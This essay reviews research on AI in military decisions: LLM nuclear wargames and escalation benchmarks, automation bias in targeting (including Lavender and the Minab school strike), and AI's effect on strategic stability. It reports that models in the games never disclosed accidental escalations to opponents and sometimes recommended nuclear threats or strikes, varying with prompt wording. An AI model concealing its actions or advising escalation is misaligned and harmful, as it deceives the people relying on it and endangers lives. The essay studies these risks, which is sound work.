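The random accidents always escalated the conflict. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and several tactical strikes, and the accidents turned them into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. The LessWrong post is right that this makes the bottom row of the table misleading for GPT-5.2.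 According to the post, the totals for the other levels also include accidents.

When a model's move in the game was an accident, the model received a private notice of this and a prompt to consider disclosing it, yet no model ever told its opponent. In the Sinai, American monitors calmed two armies by explaining what a noise had been. A model advising a government after a stray missile launch might not suggest explaining the accident to the other side.

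The rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the totals. The absence of concessions is weaker evidence, because a player who understood the scoring would have had little reason to concede.

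### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from acquiring them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding or removing a sentence or two. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

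In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose to use them.

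It is hard to say whether 8 to 23 percent is high. Picking at random would give 40 percent, because two of the five options are nuclear. The researchers did not ask human experts the same questions, and experts might have made nuclear threats just as often. Recommending the use of nuclear weapons is also very different from recommending a threat to use them, so an official learns less from the combined rate than from the two separate rates.

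The nuclear share varied widely with the country being advised. Averaged over all models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect knowledge of the countries' nuclear policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use, and in a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group, which covered foreign policy more broadly, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

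Asking the same question again often changed the answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

| Model | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
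| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Inconsistency matters as much as a high average. Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear threat in 10 percent of their answers. The first always does so in the same tenth of scenarios and never in the others, so testers can find those scenarios and warn people about them. The second has a 10 percent chance of doing so in any scenario, so a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten. If an official asks the second model the same question five times, the chance that it recommends a nuclear threat at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. An official who already wants to make the threat can keep asking until the model recommends it, then present that answer to colleagues.

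Rare answers are even harder to find. If a model recommends a nuclear strike 2 percent of the time on some prompt, there is about a 90 percent chance that five runs will include no such recommendation. Evaluators would need about 150 runs without a strike recommendation to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2 percent. DeepSeek is closest to the erratic model, since 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones.

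Some of the inconsistency comes from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options every time and ran the models at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and a lower setting would have made the answers steadier. But at a low enough temperature, a model that gives waiting and threatening almost equal probability would choose the same one every time, and the user would not see how close the choice was. A consistent model is also not necessarily a safe one. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

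Some models did well on one subject and badly on another. In the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time. On arms control, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70 percent of answers, although Gemini had chosen not to escalate in a crisis more often than any other model. The fixed options probably overstate the models' opposition to cooperation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a few arms control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

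### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about such results is premature, because users can reduce escalation without technical training. They used Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make its answers safe, to rerun part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They expected it to be harder to restrain than the models in the original study. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version ten times.

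| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice from research on escalation | | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction in the last row asked the model to write down "private thoughts about the de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before it chose its actions. This added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and nuclear actions fell to zero from an already low total of about six across all ten runs. Giving the model researchers' findings about escalation had much less effect than asking it to think about how to avoid escalation.

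These are large effects for so little work, and the methods are worth trying for anyone who uses a model in a crisis. But the results come from one small model, and the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always advised giving way would score very well. Payne's open-ended games show the danger of too much restraint. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player, and it lost to opponents that took advantage of this. A lower average score does not show that a model can judge when a threat is worth making, which is what military staff need.

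Prompts can also make nuclear answers more likely. When Jensen and colleagues added one sentence calling the situation a threat to the country's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike, nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models did not change significantly. The language a model reasons in can matter too. The same researchers cite a 2026 study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If a 50-word prompt can make a model's advice more cautious, a frightened or ambitious official can remove that effect by deleting the prompt.

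### From a game to a briefing room

An article in War on the Rocks argues that games between language models show something about the models but very little about nuclear crises that people control. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses a similar method, does not claim that models behave like human leaders or states. This caution is justified, and Payne's results are poor evidence that nuclear threats would fail between real governments. They are more relevant to how a model might behave as an adviser.

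A briefing is very different from a war game. An official would normally ask an open question, argue with the answer and compare it with what colleagues think. The model would have documents to search and instructions from the department that runs it. No published test has settled whether a model would also write differently if the prompt did not read like a game. It might, since its training text includes a great deal of fiction and strategy in which nuclear weapons go off. But military staffs often write up real crises in much the same language as exercises, so a model might not respond to the two very differently.

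The experiments give stronger evidence that models' advice varies than about how often models make a particular recommendation. Deadlines, the country's name, an extra sentence or asking again changed what models recommended, across different designs and research groups. That variation would probably persist in a real ministry, where officials would be writing the prompts in a hurry, but the exact percentages could easily be quite different.

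Two sources suggest more hopeful uses for the same tendencies. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that models could help leaders explore, before a crisis, where escalation tends to get out of control. That would be useful if the models' mistakes resembled human ones, and Payne agrees that researchers would first have to calibrate the models against people. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical third-party system that could veto a nuclear escalation but never propose one. It would guard against a false alarm, but it would have to allow real retaliation, because an enemy who expected a veto would have less to fear from striking first.

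All the models in these experiments are older than those in use at the end of 2026, and newer ones may be more restrained or more consistent. Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not help, which is a reason not to assume so. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that officials will use, including its instructions, documents and tools. A government would have to repeat those tests whenever the supplier replaced the model.

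## Human approval as a safeguard

Governments that use AI in war usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign in Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Whether human approval prevents mistakes depends on the conditions in which the person decides.

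A reviewer needs time to look at the target, information that does not come from the machine, enough knowledge to suspect that the machine is wrong, and the authority to refuse. Three of these may not be enough. An analyst who has an hour but only the machine's own file to read will probably repeat the machine's mistake. Stanislav Petrov had some of all four in 1983, including a satellite picture to compare with the computer's alarm.

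### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, produces errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People reject a program's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes even when they have evidence that the program is more reliable.

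During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system acted on its false alarms. On the night of 22 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the software classified it as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

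On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system falsely detected a missile and shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and called for more operator control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even a small error rate was dangerous. The same is true of sentry guns at a border.

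The crew of the USS Vincennes made the reverse mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a fighter diving towards them. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner's takeoff.

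*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the crew's rejection of a correct identification as algorithm aversion, which is a little too simple. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and the navy's inquiry found that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread the data. It is not clear that anyone saw the correct altitude and decided the computer was wrong. Following the computer would have saved the passengers in 1988, but doing so killed three airmen in 2003, so trusting it less is no better as a general rule than trusting it more.

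### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. An adviser then offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer.

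The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether it was right. Cadets in one of the nine conditions received no advice. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in 2022, who were the university-educated participants aged 25 or under in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

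The main results cover only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because, unlike the percentages above it, it excludes rounds in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. Skill matters because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77 percent. Even after the adjustment, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI.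 They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while that description made little difference to the public.

The figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, about 524 easier rounds would have had that advice, close to the 516 in the table. The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

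They also say they can't prove that training explains the cadets' better results. Three years separated the two surveys, all the cadets were at an American academy, and people who choose West Point may already differ from other students. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, and it lasted a median of 12 minutes, too short for anyone to develop the trust that comes from using a system for months.

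### When a better machine gets less checking

People's trust in a machine can grow as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

There is nothing mysterious about this. Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes. If the machine is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer finds a mistake for every two hours of checking. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, he checks for 20 hours per mistake, and most of his experience tells him that he is wasting his time. So he checks less carefully, and the errors that reach the target may increase:

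Older machine: 10 errors per 100 targets × 20% missed = 2

Better machine: 4 errors per 100 targets × 60% missed = 2.4

These numbers are invented, and the effect has a limit. A machine that makes one error per 100 targets does better than both even if the reviewer misses every error. One remedy is already used in airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of harmless bags to keep screeners alert. A military headquarters could plant false targets in its lists in the same way and measure how many its reviewers catch.

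### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, Israel used a program called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack and another called Lavender to search its records for suspected militants. The army does not dispute using such software but describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The claims that human checks were minimal come mainly from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the marks were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 people in about five 40-hour weeks. With a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. The army replied that analysts were required to examine each target independently.

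Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, the error rate was partly a choice. A program of this kind scores each person, and someone sets the minimum score for putting a name on the list. Lowering that minimum produces more targets and more mistakes, however long an officer then spends reviewing each name.

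No public record supports the review times or the error rate, and outsiders can rarely tell what part software played in a particular strike. Diamond, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Israeli precision-guided munition likely killed group of children playing foosball in Gaza*, had three experts review images of the damage and shrapnel from an attack that killed 11 children. They concluded that the weapon was probably a precision-guided munition, but such evidence can't show who or what chose the target.

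### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures show that a wall or fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had its own website, but the American target database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

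Most of what the public knows about how this led to a strike comes from unnamed officials. Those involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the error resulted from many small failures (also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reports that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified.

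The databases did carry warnings that some records were out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quotes sources who said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, the people with the authority to stop the strike had a reason to doubt the target but were in a hurry.

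The role of AI is harder to establish. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data for American commanders. According to The Washington Post, Maven, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the school's outdated record went into Maven with the other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

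If Maven's users saw no need to look further because it gave no warning, they made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) blame people rather than AI. Even if Maven worked as Palantir intended, it could still have given its users false confidence.

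Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time. That figure has little bearing on Minab, where the problem was an old label on a known building. Armed forces made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address.

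The outdated record and the decision to bypass the warnings could explain the strike even if AI had played no part. Maven probably contributed mainly by speeding up targeting, since it helped the United States hit over 1,000 targets in a day, more than its staff could recheck. A firmer judgement has to wait for the inquiry's report, which officials in October 2026 planned to withhold until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

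### Minutes per target

The officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That is not the time anyone spent checking each target, which is not public. A simple calculation shows what was possible. If a reviewer works ten hours a day, then

minutes per target = reviewers × 600 ÷ targets per day

The Trump administration cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. By 11 March, the war's twelfth day, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, an average of 458 a day.

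| Reviewers | Targets per day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (team before the cuts) | 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| 1 (team after the cuts) | 1,000 | 36 seconds |
| 1 | 458 | 79 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 hour |

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. The officials don't know whether a review would have caught the error.

Staff can check fixed targets before a war begins, so the first day did not have to be as bad as the table suggests. Ten reviewers working for 20 days could have given each of 1,000 targets two hours. However, the planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, and the White House's demand for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise the list.

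Independent information is more useful than a longer look at the same file. A recent satellite picture or a search for the school's name could have exposed the mistake in minutes, but someone who looked only at the database would still have seen a Guard facility listed after an hour.

Software can also direct the reviewers' attention. If it flagged the 50 targets in 1,000 with the oldest records or the most signs of civilian use, one reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each. Bloomberg reports that some experts want an automatic check against public maps. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and the tool has reportedly caught some. But at Minab the databases already had warnings, so a flag needs to block the strike until a named person has examined the evidence and cleared the target. Staff must also not assume that all unflagged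 targets are safe to strike.

Automation also removes people who might notice a targeting mistake by chance. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an American corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Most of those 2,000 were not there to question targets, but some of them could have done so.

### Tired soldiers and tireless machines

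Soldiers also shoot the wrong people without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. The platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised his men to shoot, and they wounded two other Rangers.

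Like a robot sentry, a machine would have had less need to shoot first, and it would not have been exhausted or vengeful. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers as they are in combat, not with an ideal soldier who has time to think.

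Ramos still wants a person to decide. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in a street where a crouching child might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. This seems right for current machines. He presents the limit as permanent, but his own case does not prove that it is. His judgement failed, and he accepts that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions.

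No public trial has compared soldiers alone, machines alone and the two together in the same realistic combat. Until one does, the claim that machines would make fewer mistakes remains a hypothesis, though a reasonable one for some tasks. It is strongest for missile defence, where a crew may have only a minute to respond. It is weakest for close fighting among civilians, where fear and fatigue cause the most harm but machines are also least reliable at identifying threats. It applies least to Minab, because the people who approved that list were not under fire.

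Both sides of this argument could accept software that is allowed to stop an attack but not to approve one. It would sometimes block an attack on a legitimate target. In a firefight, the delay could get soldiers killed, but for a building that has stood in the same place for years, it would usually last only as long as it takes to look at a new photograph.

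## AI and stability between major powers

Waiting for a new photograph before striking a building usually does little harm, but the commanders of two opposing fleets with automatic weapons may feel that they can't wait at all. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls a balance between armed rivals stable when neither feels pressure to strike first, so that war comes only if somebody deliberately chooses it. AI could upset that balance if opposing machines escalated a clash before people could intervene, or if software found the nuclear forces that each side relies on keeping hidden. It could also do so if one country came close to a lead in AI so large that its rivals attacked while they still could.

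### Machines reacting to machines

On 6 May 2010 a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the American stock market. The algorithm sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The main share indices were already down more than 4 percent that day. They fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary copied in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The recovery began after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

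The trading algorithm helped cause the crash without being programmed to, because it treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers when much of that volume came from programs trading the same contracts among themselves. A warship's software might similarly mistake a burst of radar signals for the start of an attack, when another ship's software had only switched on its radars in response to the first ship.

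Let *k* be the average number of shots that each shot draws in reply. If *k* is 0.5, the first shot leads to a total of two and the exchange dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each round is 10 percent bigger than the last, and the damage depends on how many rounds pass before someone steps in. Say that takes two minutes:

One round every ten seconds: 1.1¹² = 3 times the first round

One round every second: 1.1¹²⁰ = about 93,000 times the first round

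Both sides would run out of missiles long before reaching the second figure, and before anyone had worked out what was happening. But speed does little harm if *k* is below one. Two missile defences that shoot only at incoming missiles can't set each other off, however fast they are, because neither fires anything that the other should shoot at.

The comparison with the stock market understates the risk of escalation in one way and overstates it in another. An exchange can halt all the traders at once and cancel absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can halt two navies at once or undo a sinking. However, trading programs are built to deal with each other thousands of times a second, whereas most weapons are far apart and have little ammunition. Going from sinking a few drones to bombing air bases would also normally take orders from generals and ministers. The flash crash is therefore good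 evidence that fast programs can together produce something none of their owners wanted, but it provides little evidence about how far a war would spread.

People might give up their own ability to slow escalation. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese writers foresee a battlefield "singularity" and American ones "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for human control. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, worries that leaders who expect to be too slow will authorise responses in advance, before they understand the situation.

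### A wargame with thinking machines

RAND tried out such a crisis in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. It pitted China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many AI and uncrewed systems. Players could set these to different degrees of autonomy. Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the main moves:

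1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but the carrier is too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. The United States and Japan hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China just watches.
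3. Directed by its AI, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China starts unrestricted submarine operations. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks, and China shoots down uncrewed aircraft that are hunting its submarines.
5. The United States and Japan sink a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These are the first deaths.
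6. China fires missiles at their fleet, which withdraws with casualties. China declares victory, and the American side says it would next have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's sequence looks more like misunderstanding, because the blockade was slow and the first deaths followed a decision by the side that had mostly kept people in charge. China may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft was a low-risk way to apply pressure, and it learned too late how much the other side would tolerate. Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, although the enemy can't see them. China's lack of response to the exercises doesn't show whether it was deterred or unaware.

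RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The worst arrangement is for machines to decide while people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan had the safer arrangement, but it left China to choose when to escalate. A government that feels it is always reacting may not keep that arrangement for long.

This was a single game, with no run of the same crisis without AI for comparison, and RAND calls the study exploratory. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes crisis games from 2023 that allowed comparison by randomly varying the rival's level of AI. The level had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they generally tried to combine several instruments of power. This result makes panic over a rival's AI look less likely, but it provides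 little evidence about accidents at sea, because CSIS tested how people behave when they are unsure about a rival's AI, not what happens when two sides' machines encounter each other.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran the wargames in which national security professionals showed more restraint over a lost drone. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each half an hour to respond to the shooting down of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and three had lost a plane and its crew of four. All three teams that lost a crew proposed a retaliatory strike, and none of the drone teams did, as Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* also reports. If three of the seven teams would have retaliated whatever they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a dead crew is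 1 in 35. In his separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports the view that drones add "new rungs on the escalation ladder". Governments can use drones to confront each other without killing anyone, but they may also confront each other more often. In *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) asked experts and members of the public about sending aircraft into contested areas and about shooting down a rival's aircraft. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* gives the results.

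| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Would send it into contested territory | almost 70% | 38% |
| Would shoot down a rival's | 71% | 58% |

Treat these shares, very roughly, as the chances that a government would act. Then

Drone sent and shot down: 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50

Crewed aircraft sent and shot down: 0.38 × 0.58 = 0.22

Shootdowns would be more than twice as common with drones as with crewed aircraft. Drones would therefore reduce the number of retaliatory strikes only if the loss of a drone were less than 44 percent as likely to provoke one as the loss of a crewed aircraft. The ratio for Lin-Greenberg's teams was well below that.

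Real governments respond less consistently to the loss of a drone. When President Trump called off the air strike on Iran over a lost drone in June 2019, the United States launched a cyberattack instead. In late May 2026 Iran shot down an American MQ-1 drone, and American aircraft bombed Iranian air defences and a drone control station. Iran said that it had struck back, and Kuwait reported incoming drones and missiles, according to Associated Press' *US bombs Iranian military sites and Kuwait is hit by drone* (2026). No American had been hurt, but the two countries were in a shaky ceasefire, and the American military listed the drone as one of several provocations. Losing only a machine probably makes it easier for leaders to avoid escalation if they want to, but after months of war there was much less escalation left to avoid.

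### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Countries protect their ability to retaliate mostly by hiding their missiles in submarines and on trucks that keep moving. AI could make hiding harder by combining satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals fast enough to follow the trucks. It could also search for submarines in the noise picked up by sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

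Finding a truck is only the start of destroying it. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 30 minutes later. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of

π × 20² = about 1,260 square kilometres

If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 45 warheads for one truck. Fewer would be enough if the truck had to stay on roads. Faster software shortens the analysis but not the missile's flight. Horowitz adds that the attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, across a large country, while the enemy tried to hide them.

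Missing even a few would be disastrous. The table assumes 100 launchers and an equal, independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 90 percent success rate against moving trucks, which would be remarkably high, should still expect ten missiles in return. But assuming that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' favors the defender, because an attacker that had broken into the network that tells the launchers where to go might find all of them at once.

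Submarines are harder to find, but there are fewer of them. Horowitz doubts that sensors and underwater drones will make the oceans transparent. The drones would have to be quiet and stay out for a long time on small batteries, and they couldn't easily report a submarine they heard because communicating under water is difficult. A rival would need a very large number of sensors, and advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI, even to watch British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages. But Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so a rival would need to follow only that one.

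The side hiding its weapons can respond with decoys, tunnels, more launchers and false signals to mislead the software. It can also jam satellites or wreck sensors on the seabed. Some responses are dangerous in a crisis. For example, sending every launcher and submarine out of its base looks like preparation for war. A government could also choose cheaper but even more dangerous responses, such as planning to fire on warning or letting local commanders launch without further orders.

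### When beliefs run ahead of the technology

In the example above, ten launchers would survive an attack. An attacker who wrongly believed the 99.9 percent figure might strike and face ten nuclear missiles in return. A defender who believed it would expect to lose everything, and would therefore have reason to fire at the first alarm, even if the other side had no plan to attack. Either mistake could start a nuclear war even if AI had not improved.

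A RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn (2018) examined this danger. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the experts RAND consulted thought that better analysis of sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. One of the co-authors said in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate."

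Horowitz generalizes this into an account of how trust in a technology changes. At first, people expect more of the technology than it can do and rely on it too much. He considers this the most dangerous period, especially if enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy software that still has serious faults. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which people rely on the technology less than they should. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. In a nuclear command post, the same distrust could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, people eventually come to trust the technology as much as its performance warrants.

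A government with secure nuclear forces has less reason to automate retaliation, and Horowitz expects governments that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted. If he is right, a country that learns to track a rival's submarines could see this backfire, because the rival might automate its retaliation.

He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet, and that some technologies never go through a period of hype. It is also hard to know which period one is in until it has passed. The bigger problem is that his third stage depends on experience. Officers can learn the limits of their own software by using it, but they cannot practise with a rival's secret system, so their fear of it may take much longer to correct. The CSIS games are somewhat reassuring, since players who were unsure about a rival's AI did not change their strategy, but their decisions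 did not put a real country at risk.

### Would a decisive lead bring peace?

Some people hope to escape the problem by getting far ahead in AI. They expect AI to speed up research and production until its owner has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A rival considering an attack would then have almost no chance of success. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at every kind of intellectual work.

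Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first to AGI would be enough to secure dominance. If AI improves in small steps, the leading country may be only a step or two ahead, while dominance might require a lead of fifteen. A rival could narrow the gap by stealing the leading model or training its own on the leader's outputs. Factories would still have to turn better designs into weapons. Very rapid progress, with AI improving AI, might create a decisive lead, but they argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

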